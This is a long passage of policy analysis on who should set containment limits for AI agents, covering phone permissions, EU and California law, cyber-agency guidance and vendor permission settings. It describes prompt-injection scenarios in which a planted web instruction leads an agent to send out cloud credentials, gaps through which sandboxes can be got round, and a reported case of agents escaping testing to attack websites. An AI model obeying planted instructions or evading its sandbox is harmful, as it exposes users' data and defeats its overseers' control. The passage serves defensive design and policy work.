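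Access to files also became narrower. When Felt and colleagues wrote, an app with the storage permission could read and change files that other apps had saved on the phone's memory card. Google has since restricted most apps to their own files and certain shared media, and both systems let a user share a few photos with an app without giving it access to the whole library. As with Chromium's file picker, the user gives permission by choosing the photo.

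Users couldn't have made these changes themselves. They could only respond to the permission prompts that Google and Apple designed, and for years those prompts had no option for "just this once" or "only this photo".

Permission prompts remain incomplete. *Intent-Aware Permission Architecture* (2022) objects that Android names the kind of data an app wants but not why the app wants it or how far it will use it. Apple lets developers add an explanation to the prompt, and Wijesekera and colleagues cite a study in which users were significantly more likely to agree when the prompt included one. That doesn't mean they made better decisions, because the explanation comes from the developer who wants the access.

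### Who decides which apps may run

The biggest fights over phones have been about which apps people can install, and on what terms. Apple long allowed ordinary iPhone users to install apps only from its own store. In the EU, the law now requires Apple to permit other stores. Apple still checks those stores' apps through a process it calls notarization, which the European Commission is investigating, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026).

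Android has always let people install apps from outside Google's own store, which is known as sideloading. Google's developer verification programme now requires developers to confirm their identity with Google and register their apps, or users will no longer be able to install them in the normal way. The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google will start extending the rules worldwide in January 2027, first to seven app distributors and then, over several months, to every source of apps.

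Google's main argument is about scams. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), written for Google, describes criminals who frighten people over the phone and talk them through turning off their security settings. An ordinary warning is little use to people while a scammer is telling them to ignore it.

Google has therefore kept an override but made it slow. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The user turns on a setting in the developer menu, proves her identity, confirms that nobody is pressuring her and restarts the phone. She then waits 24 hours before she can allow unverified apps, for seven days or indefinitely. The restart is meant to cut off a scammer's call or remote connection, and the wait gives the victim time to think or ask for help.

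The one-day wait is a cleverer override than a dialog that asks the user to accept responsibility. It delays an expert only once, and it removes the urgency that a scammer's trick depends on. It would also have helped against something like Anthropic's phishing exercise, if the attacker had needed the employee to switch off a sandbox first. But there is little evidence yet on how many scams the wait will stop. Forsythe cites an estimate that consumers worldwide lost $442 billion to scams in a year, but that figure covers all scams, not just those involving unverified apps.

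The campaign Keep Android Open objects to the programme itself. It says developers will have to pay Google a fee, accept its terms and hand over government identification before they can share an app, even with friends. It also argues that people bought Android phones because Google promised they could run whatever they liked. Google has met some of these objections by letting students and hobbyists share an app with up to 50 devices without a fee or an identity check.

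The campaign also says that an update will "irrevocably" end the right to run unapproved software. That is wrong as long as the override exists, but it may not be permanent. The team behind F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, points out that Google delivers the override through Google Play Services and not the operating system. According to *Google Unveils Its "Advanced Flow" for Unverified Third-Party App Installation*, the team warns that Google could therefore restrict or remove it at any time without the user's consent. Defenders of user control fear that a vendor could do the same to an agent's open mode.

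Google says registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations. That suggests Google's new sideloading rules will rarely affect most people, but the figure counts installations, so it barely reflects a small app that matters a great deal to a few hundred users. People can avoid the rules altogether by replacing their phone's software with a version of Android that Google hasn't certified, though few have the skill or patience to do so. Sharma (2026), in *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect*, reports that LineageOS, one such version, won't adopt the verification system.

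App stores also give their owners commercial power. In July 2026, the EU fined Google €890 million, partly for restricting developers who sell through its Play Store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The case is a reason to be cautious when a company that profits from its store says a new restriction is for users' safety, though it doesn't show that the scam argument is insincere.

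None of the requirements that Keep Android Open lists concerns the sandbox, which limits what each app can reach, whoever made it. Verification only establishes who made the app. People seem to accept a fixed limit from the vendor much more readily when it applies equally to every app and doesn't let the vendor choose among developers. An agent's vendor could likewise isolate the commands its agent runs without deciding which tools or websites users may connect.

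### Why agent permissions are harder to write

Phone permissions work as well as they do because they cover a short list of things that rarely change. "Location" means much the same in every app. But a single permission to "send email" could let an agent confirm a dentist's appointment or forward a company's customer records.

One permission can also serve many purposes on a phone, as the apps that tracked people in the background showed. But an app's purpose is usually narrow enough for the user to notice when a request doesn't fit. In Wijesekera and colleagues' study, participants thought 71% of the requests they were willing to allow were necessary for the app's main function. A user can tell that an alarm clock app doesn't need her location, but she can't judge an agent's requests this way, because its function is to do whatever she asks. She has to judge each request against the current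 task, which may have changed since she granted the permission.

An app also does what its developer wrote. The code changes only with updates or new instructions from the developer's servers, so a store or a researcher can test it and learn something that holds for other users. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, and a sentence planted in a web page can change them. A user may have good reason to trust the vendor and still be unable to predict what the agent will do with access to her email.

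This makes broad categories less useful. When participants in Yan's study set phone-like rules for an agent, they mostly chose "ask". Narrower categories would be more precise, but a separate permission for every combination of action, recipient and purpose would bring back the long list that hardly anyone read.

Automatic removal of permissions would also need to change for agents. An app that goes unopened probably doesn't need its permissions, but somebody may use an agent every day after granting it access to her bank for a single payment. The vendor would have to track when the agent last used each permission, not just when the user last opened the agent.

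The sandbox carries over to agents much better, as it did from browsers, because it doesn't depend on knowing the purpose of an action.

### Agents that operate other apps

Google has begun to let an agent work across apps. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes the two main ways Android does this. With App Functions, an app's developer lets an assistant request particular actions, such as sending a message or creating a note. With Computer Control, the assistant opens an app in a separate virtual window and operates it as a person would. It could read a shopping list in one app and then order each item in a supermarket's app.

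App Functions fits the older model of consent fairly well, because both the app and the user choose which tasks to make available. For Computer Control, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. If the supermarket doesn't want an agent in its app, the dispute is the same as the one between Amazon and Perplexity.

Computer Control also bypasses much of the sandbox's protection, as Chrome's agent does with site isolation. Apps still can't read each other's files, but the assistant can read one app's screen and type what it finds into another.

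So far, Google has reserved Computer Control for its own services, such as its assistant Gemini. On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to give competing assistants equal access to this and ten other Android features in the EU. Google must do so in the next major version of Android, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest, but it has an extra year for one voice feature.

Apple's closest equivalent to App Functions is App Intents, introduced in 2022, which lets developers define actions that Siri and the Shortcuts app can carry out. iOS has traditionally given ordinary apps no way to press buttons in other apps. This protects users from a hijacked assistant, but it also prevents companies other than Apple from building an assistant that works across the whole phone.

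Under the Commission's decision, Google may require assistants to get certified before they use the five most sensitive features, including App Functions and Computer Control. Independent bodies will take part in certification, each application must get an answer within four weeks, and Google can't add commercial conditions. If Google has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users, it can also temporarily suspend an assistant.

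Wolters Kluwer criticises this arrangement because Google approves the certifiers and writes the detailed criteria for its competitors. One condition is that an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which a regulator can't easily test. In an earlier decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who could benefit. According to the article, the Commission most likely changed its approach because it considers agents riskier than connected devices.

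That judgment seems right, since a hijacked assistant with Computer Control could use almost anything on the phone. But the risk comes from Gemini as well as its competitors, so a certification that only competitors need would still leave users to trust Google about its own assistant.

Users will also decide which assistants can use each feature, but the Commission leaves the technical details to Google. How specific the consent is matters a great deal. If a user agrees to Computer Control once for the whole phone, an assistant that orders her groceries can also open her banking app, which requiring separate consent for each app would prevent.

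## What law and official guidance require

Laws and official guidance generally make vendors responsible for supplying agents with safe settings and deployers responsible for how they use those agents. None of the main laws or guidance documents prohibits a vendor from offering an override. Several duties under European law haven't taken effect yet. Legislators also wrote most of the law for software or AI in general, so regulators and courts still have to decide how it applies to limits on what an agent can reach.

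The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | What it asks of the vendor | What it asks of the deployer | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers and monitor the system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Supply the product with secure default settings | Nothing | Main duties from 11 December 2027 |
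| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by a defective product | Nothing, unless it substantially modifies the product | For products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Not to blame the AI's autonomy in court | The same | Since January 2026 |
| Guidance from six cyber agencies | Build in containment and defaults that fail safely | Grant little access and approve high-impact actions | Voluntary |
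| Singapore's OpenClaw case study | Very little | Add the missing guardrails | Voluntary |

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act calls the vendor the "provider". The duties that matter most for containment apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the article, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. An agent like Summer Yue's, which she couldn't stop from her phone, might not meet that standard.

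Article 14 leaves open whether the provider or the deployer should set the limits. The provider must identify suitable oversight measures before it sells the system, but it can build them in, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do some of each. It could therefore comply by fixing a boundary in the product or by telling the deployer to create one. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so leaving everything to the deployer should become harder to justify as agents act more freely.

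The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Anthropic's testers showed a closely related problem when they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A provider that offered approval prompts as the only oversight measure for a high-risk agent would have to explain why people could be expected to read them.

A recital, which explains a law but imposes no duties of its own, comes closer to describing a containment boundary. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This rules out an override by the agent but not by the people in charge of it.

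Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that they must monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* shows that deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources for this.

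The duty to follow instructions gives the provider's documentation legal weight. If the instructions for a high-risk agent require the sandbox to stay on, an administrator who switches it off puts the company in breach of the law. If the instructions only call full access "not recommended", as OpenAI's documentation for Codex does, it is less clear whether granting that access breaks the law.

This could tempt a provider to shift blame to the deployer by writing strict instructions, while keeping customers happy with an easy override. Article 14 counters this somewhat by requiring oversight to address reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

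Many people who run agents have no duties under Article 26. VDE, a German technical association, quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. When an employee uses an agent at work, the deployer is normally the employer. The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also exempts free and open-source systems, unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

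### When an agent counts as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for, not on how much it can reach. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is intended for a use listed in Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and keeping critical infrastructure safe.

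The Act assigns its strictest duties according to what an agent is used for, not how much damage it could do through the systems it can reach. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk even if it could only read one folder. A coding agent that could delete a company's live database usually would not, because software development isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. This makes sense for a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, since an unfair hiring decision can do serious harm without any access to a computer's files.

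General-purpose agents are harder to classify because people use them for many things. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would require providers to describe a system's intended purpose consistently across all their materials, including the various uses of a general-purpose system. A vendor that called its agent a general assistant in its terms of service but advertised it for screening applicants would have trouble avoiding the high-risk rules.

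Adding an approval prompt wouldn't help the vendor either. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, reports that under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The law requires oversight of high-risk systems, so providing it can't exempt a system from that category. The draft also addresses agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A company couldn't avoid classification by dividing a hiring decision among several agents.

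The draft isn't binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, and expected its direction to influence national authorities from 2027.

A deployer can also make an ordinary agent high-risk by changing its purpose. If a firm sets up a general office agent to screen applicants, Article 25 of the Act can make the firm the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Giving the agent access to more folders wouldn't have this effect by itself.

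Regulators can't enforce Articles 14 and 26 yet, though companies can follow them voluntarily. The rules for the Annex III uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

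### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, addresses defaults in much more detail. It covers "products with digital elements", roughly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A coding agent that a company sells for use on a laptop would normally qualify, whether or not it is high-risk under the AI Act.

The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and, on that basis, supply it with a secure default configuration. The user must be able to reset the product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration only for a tailor-made product.

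The Act doesn't mention sandboxes for AI agents, so a regulator would have to decide whether a particular set of defaults is secure. OpenAI would have a fairly good case because Codex runs in a sandbox by default, though the sandbox leaves most of the user's files readable. Anthropic would probably have to argue that Claude Code's automatic reviewer provides enough protection with the sandbox off, which would be harder because Anthropic has said the reviewer is no substitute for a sandbox. A commercial vendor with OpenClaw's defaults would have the weakest case, and it would still have the duty even if it said it chose those defaults for ease of use.

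Where automatic security updates are appropriate, the Act requires the manufacturer to switch them on by default and give users a clear and easy way to opt out. Legislators evidently thought that most people should get the protection without having to ask for it, and that those with a reason to refuse it should be able to.

The manufacturer must also tell users how changes to the product can affect the security of their data. A vendor that offers a "full access" mode would therefore need to explain what that mode exposes. Labeling it "dangerous" may not be enough if the vendor doesn't also explain that commands can now read the developer's cloud credentials and send them anywhere. The Act doesn't require the developer or her employer to keep the default.

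It also largely excludes non-commercial open-source projects and many services that run entirely in the cloud. An agent in a remote browser might therefore be exempt from the secure-default rule, even though a similar agent on a laptop has to meet it.

As adopted, the Act requires secure defaults from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had a narrower duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning due within 24 hours of learning about one. Reporting should help authorities discover flaws in agents sooner, but it doesn't require anyone to change an agent's settings.

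### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act lets regulators act against a manufacturer, while the new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation. The directive treats software as a product and applies, through the laws of each EU country, to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

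A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. Once the Cyber Resilience Act forbids insecure defaults, an agent that has them would therefore be easier to challenge as defective.

The directive has no special rule for changed settings, so their effect depends on who made the change and who was harmed. If a user switches off a sandbox and loses her own photos, a court can reduce or refuse her compensation because she was partly at fault. If a firm switches it off and a customer loses photos, the firm's conduct doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the customer, as long as the agent was defective and the defect contributed to the loss.

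Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can also be liable as its manufacturer. Choosing an option in the vendor's menu probably wouldn't count, because the vendor created the option and should have considered its risks. Rewriting the agent to remove its sandbox and then selling it would be a much clearer case.

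Under the directive, only private individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Pure financial loss and breaches of privacy aren't grounds for a claim by themselves, which excludes some of the harm a leaked customer database is most likely to cause.

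Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt here too. EU law therefore requires the least of projects like OpenClaw, whose default settings leave the most to the user. There are good reasons to protect volunteers who publish free code, and a company that sells a product built on that code can still be liable. But someone who installs the free version directly may have no manufacturer to claim against.

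### What six cyber agencies advise

Official guidance has moved faster than legislation. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

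Taken literally, this would rule out running a coding agent on a laptop that holds the keys to a customer database. Many companies will ignore advice that strict, though they could partly comply by moving the keys off the laptop.

The guidance states which readers each part is for. It addresses the advice on design mainly to developers, and the advice on development to developers and vendors. They should:

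- build in containment mechanisms and fail-safe defaults that limit the blast radius
- give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs
- restrict it to an approved list of tools
- prevent it from changing its own privileges
- switch on detailed logging by default

A vendor can do most of this once for all its customers. The exception is deciding which permissions a particular job needs, because that requires knowledge of the job.

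The guidance addresses its parts on deployment and operation to both vendors and operators (roughly, the deployers), so its advice to the two overlaps. Only the organisation running the agent can carry out much of the advice for operators. Under the guidance, that organisation should give the agent little access at first and expand it in stages, decide who is legally accountable, and monitor what the agent does. It should also require human approval before actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, contacting an outside network or deleting critical records.

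The agencies address their guidance on secure defaults and isolation to both vendors and operators. They want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and high-risk agents to be isolated from other systems. They don't say which party should set these limits if the other has failed to, or whether an operator may loosen a vendor's default.

In three of the guidance's five scenarios, the deploying organisation gives an agent or one of its components too much access. In one, a company lets a procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool gains all of that access and approves payments. The logs look normal because the payments come from a trusted agent. A vendor could have supplied narrower permissions, but only the company knew which contracts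 the agent needed to change.

Asking for approval before every network connection would soon cause approval fatigue. Having an administrator approve a short list of addresses in advance and review additions to it would be more practical. This is consistent with the guidance, which tells organisations to classify actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed.

The agencies also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is necessary. Claude Code's auto mode fits that advice only partly, because a model applies Anthropic's rules to each action. The guidance does recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, but only as one of several overlapping protections.

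No company has to follow any of this. A court might still treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation would do, particularly if the company had read it and given an agent broad access anyway.

### Singapore's advice to OpenClaw users

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. In May, IMDA applied it to OpenClaw, a product whose developers leave most of the limits to the owner. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) groups its advice under four headings: limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help end users act responsibly.

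The case study describes OpenClaw's settings as "permissive by default" and tells users to be prepared to add guardrails themselves. Like OpenClaw's own security guide, this advice helps only users who read it. IMDA accepts that giving a personal assistant the wide access it needs to be useful involves a trade-off with safety, but says that accepting that risk should be a deliberate decision, not the result of overlooked defaults.

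Ordinary users can take some of the precautions themselves. IMDA recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, not on a computer that holds sensitive data. It also recommends giving the agent its own accounts and using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one that can do everything. A user with a spare laptop and a new email address could do much of this in an afternoon.

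Other precautions require an engineer. IMDA suggests routing all the agent's outside connections through a central program that checks them. The agent would hold only placeholder credentials, and an intermediary would swap in the real ones for each request. The off switch, network rules and logging should run on a separate system that the agent can't change. These are good protections, but someone who installed OpenClaw to sort her email is unlikely to build them.

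IMDA partly allows for this by distinguishing personal experiments from company use and customer-facing services, and it expects stronger safeguards in higher-risk business settings. But it still asks many users to each do work that the project could do once, which is the inefficiency Calabresi warned about.

Users also can't fix the software. They can only install the developers' patches and limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated "high" severity and more than ten rated "critical". A critical flaw could let a stranger take full control of a system. The developers had patched many of the listed flaws.

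IMDA warns that basic containers and virtual machines may not isolate an agent well enough, because containers share parts of the host's operating system. That reason doesn't apply to ordinary virtual machines, which run their own operating system. IMDA also advises restricting network access, which is sound in both cases.

The most useful recommendation may be to test the limits by trying to break them. A user could ask the agent to open a file it shouldn't be able to read, or ask it to clean up a folder and see whether it waits for approval before deleting anything. This would catch settings that look right but don't work, as well as gaps like the one between Claude Code's sandbox and its file-reading tool. It takes only a few minutes and doesn't require understanding how the sandbox works.

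### Standards and liability in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its approach to agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing them, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. Neither step imposed duties on vendors or deployers. For now, the six agencies refer readers to NIST's older work, including its advice on "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every request and doesn't assume anything inside the network is safe.

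California has gone further on liability with AB 316, in effect since January 2026. The law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to both vendors and deployers.

AB 316 removes only the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A vendor can therefore blame the deployer for switching off the sandbox, and the deployer can blame the vendor for a badly designed switch. The law doesn't settle which of them is liable, but it keeps the dispute focused on decisions made by people.

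### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack tests a vendor's responsibility when no customer was involved. The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws that are not specific to AI: the unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers activities that harm or endanger the public.

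The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its experimental models were dangerous, removed their usual protections and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. AB 316 encourages this kind of argument, which focuses on the company's choices rather than the agents' autonomy.

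California also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its containment. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes, but the state says it didn't follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one policy it allegedly broke was the continuous monitoring promised in its safety framework. If the court accepts this argument, other vendors will have a reason to describe their sandboxes accurately. A vendor could face legal trouble for claiming that a sandbox "protects your files" if commands inside it can read almost all of them.

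An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The fact that other labs have the same problem could matter if the court asks what precautions were reasonable at the time, but it doesn't show that OpenAI managed the problem well.

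The state argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, pay penalties and change how it operates.

The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Headwaters Wire reports a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI could owe far more if the court counted every customer who received a misleading statement.

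An order requiring OpenAI to change its practices might matter more, because a judge could require particular network limits or monitoring during tests, and the court would then be setting part of the boundary. No court has yet ruled on California's claims. Even a ruling for the state would offer little guidance on customers who loosen a vendor's default, because OpenAI controlled every setting in this case.

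### A firm loosens the default and a customer is harmed

Suppose a vendor releases a new coding agent in the EU in January 2028. Its sandbox is on by default and blocks network access. A firm that stores family photos buys the agent for its developers, but their builds keep failing without network access. The firm's administrator gives everyone's agent access to all network addresses, despite a clear warning in the vendor's documentation.

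In March, an agent reads a web page with a planted instruction, opens a file of cloud credentials on a developer's laptop and sends them to an attacker. The attacker copies the firm's customer records and deletes the stored photos. One customer pays €1,500 to have some of her photos recovered, and the attacker uses her leaked details to steal €4,000 from her bank account.

The AI Act's oversight rules wouldn't help her. They would be in force for Annex III uses by then, but a coding agent normally isn't high-risk, so the firm had no duty under Article 26 to follow the vendor's instructions. The rules also don't provide compensation.

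Her strongest claim is probably against the firm. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to keep personal data secure and lets people claim compensation when a breach of the law harms them. The firm held her records, left powerful credentials where the agent could read them, and opened the network. She could try to recover the €4,000 as well as the €1,500, though she would have to show that the theft resulted from this leak. The firm could hardly say it had no warning, since the six agencies had advised against giving agents broad access and the vendor against this particular setting.

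Her claim against the vendor is narrower. Under the Product Liability Directive, the €1,500 should qualify as the cost of restoring personal data. The €4,000 is probably a pure financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover.

She would also have to prove that the agent was defective. The vendor would reply that it supplied a safe default, gave a clear warning and couldn't have known how the firm stored its credentials. That is a good defence, and her best answer would be that the vendor should have foreseen what happened. If its own data showed that half its business customers opened the network because ordinary builds kept failing, then that use was predictable. The vendor could have offered a list of common download sites, or kept commands from reading credential files even when the network was open.

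If the court finds that a defect in the agent contributed to the loss, the vendor owes her the full €1,500 under the directive, even though the firm made things worse. The vendor owes nothing under the directive if the court finds that the agent wasn't defective. The vendor might recover part of any payment from the firm, but that would be a dispute between the two companies. The firm's change of settings therefore matters mainly as evidence about whether the agent was defective.

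A dialog in which the administrator accepted responsibility wouldn't protect the vendor from the injured woman's claim. She never saw the dialog, and the directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. The dialog might affect how the two companies divide the cost.

Different facts could change the result. If the vendor had supplied the agent with an open network, its defence would be much weaker, especially with the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on secure defaults in force. If the firm had used OpenClaw, a claim against the developers would probably fail as long as they had published it outside any commercial activity. If the claimant had run the agent herself and opened the network, a court could reduce her compensation.

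In California, she could sue both companies for negligence, and AB 316 would stop either of them from blaming the agent's autonomy. The vendor would point to the administrator's decision, and the firm would point to the sandbox's design. The court could divide the fault between them, for example 80% to the firm and 20% to the vendor. That would suit a shared decision better than an all-or-nothing ruling on whether the product was defective, but a jury would have to judge how easy the override should have been.

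In either place, she first has to find out that an agent leaked the credentials. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. That helps only if somebody kept the records. IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default saves its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears whenever it restarts.

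## Ways to divide the decision

Vendors, administrators and users can share the decision in four main ways. They can divide it by layer, so that each party chooses within limits set by the one above. They can leave it to whoever has the expertise to judge. They can divide it according to how much harm an action could do. They can also let people loosen a limit if they accept more of the liability.

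Four people show how these schemes differ. A hobbyist runs OpenClaw on a wiped spare laptop. An office worker has connected an agent to her company email. A developer's agent can reach her employer's live customer database. A security researcher who studies malicious software wants her agent to be able to contact any network address, because she can't know in advance which servers the software uses.

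### By layer

In a layered scheme, the vendor sets minimum limits, an administrator adds stricter ones, and the user chooses what the agent can reach within those limits. This suits companies because the vendor knows how agents fail, the administrator knows which systems matter most, and the user knows the task.

Codex has three built-in permission profiles: read-only, editing inside the project, and full access. An administrator can list the profiles staff may use, and Codex refuses all others. The administrator can therefore forbid full access by leaving it off the list. According to OpenAI, Codex also refuses unlisted profiles added in later versions, so staff can't use a looser new profile until the administrator allows it.

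OpenAI (2026) has published the limits it sets on its own staff's use of Codex. Staff must run Codex in read-only mode or in the project sandbox and can't choose the full access that OpenAI offers its customers. Codex can search only OpenAI's stored index of the web. It can contact a few approved addresses without asking but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. It can't contact Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text and a thief could easily collect stolen keys.

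OpenAI also lets some commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as one that displays a proposed code change. Staff have written far broader such rules for themselves, including the one that allows any command beginning with "python". An administrator who forbids full access therefore has to restrict these rules too, or users can get most of that access anyway.

A company also has to put its limits in the right file. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company's ordinary settings file allows access to one project folder, the user's own file allows access to another, and Codex gives the agent access to both. Only a managed requirement, which users can't override, limits how much access they can add.

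When several sources set sandbox limits for GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, it combines them so that the strictest ones apply, according to *GitHub Copilot Managed Settings*, a set of personal notes on the product. A user can tighten the company's sandbox but not loosen it. Administrators can also require a person's approval every time for certain actions, such as sending code to a shared server. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* explains that neither bypass mode nor an earlier "always allow" overrides this requirement.

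In June, GitHub let administrators forbid Copilot's bypass mode (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). They can now do this and still allow staff an "assisted" mode, in which an AI model approves requests it classifies as clearly safe and refers the rest to the user (GitHub, 2026). That middle option probably makes people less likely to look for another agent.

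One set of limits rarely suits a whole company, though. GitHub (2026) lets administrators mark settings that individual teams may change, so that administrators don't have to handle every request. According to the personal notes, someone in several teams generally gets the least restrictive combination. A security researcher who joins the web team for a month could therefore keep her looser settings there. GitHub makes an exception for bypass mode, where the strictest setting applies.

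Users also need a way to take back what they have allowed. Only six of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Most of the commercial agents did better.

The biggest gap in the layered scheme is that many people have no administrator. A hobbyist gets the vendor's minimum limits and any he adds himself, and the scheme doesn't specify what that minimum should be.

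### When a policy fails to apply

An administrator's policy can fail without anyone noticing. A company can distribute Copilot's policy as a file, but GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that the policy doesn't restrict a computer that never receives the file. A policy sent through GitHub's servers covers only people who use Copilot through the company's plan. If someone has licences from two organisations, the right policy may reach them only if they have selected the right organisation in a billing menu in their personal settings. OpenAI avoids this problem with its own staff by making Codex accept only logins to the company's workspace.

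The limits also don't cover every program equally. GitHub (2026) extended its policies to the Copilot app and cloud agent in July, and said that someone could install an unvetted plug-in in any program the policy didn't cover. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, the detailed rules about commands and files still apply only to some kinds of session.

Even a policy that covers everyone can take effect late for some users. GitHub (2026) reported in February that Copilot policy updates weren't reaching some business users correctly. Newly enabled models might not appear for them, which is a mild problem. But if a new restriction were delayed in the same way, users would keep the access it was supposed to remove. GitHub fixed the fault and added an alert for backlogs.

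If any settings file contains the older type of sandbox setting, Codex uses it and ignores the newer profile that someone chose as the default. A managed list of profiles prevents this, but OpenAI suggests that companies also keep an older restriction until every computer runs a recent version.

Good design makes such failures less dangerous. If an administrator mistypes the setting for bypass mode, Copilot's command-line tool forbids the mode. Administrators can also set Copilot to stop working if its sandbox can't start, whereas Claude Code by default then runs commands without one. Another setting makes Copilot fetch the current policy each time it starts, although users then need a network connection to work normally.

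Administrators still have to check that their policies are in force. Visual Studio Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes a command that shows which policy values apply and where each came from. A more direct test is to try to turn on bypass mode on an ordinary employee's computer.

### By expertise

Anthropic argues for dividing the decision according to what users can judge. Its example is a terminal command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. Most developers can read that command, but most office workers can't. When the typical user lacks the expertise to approve an exception, Anthropic wants administrators to set a boundary without exceptions.

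Claude Code has a program outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. A tired user or a persuasive planted instruction can cause it to make an exception. The original Claude Cowork had no such program, so neither could get an exception this way.

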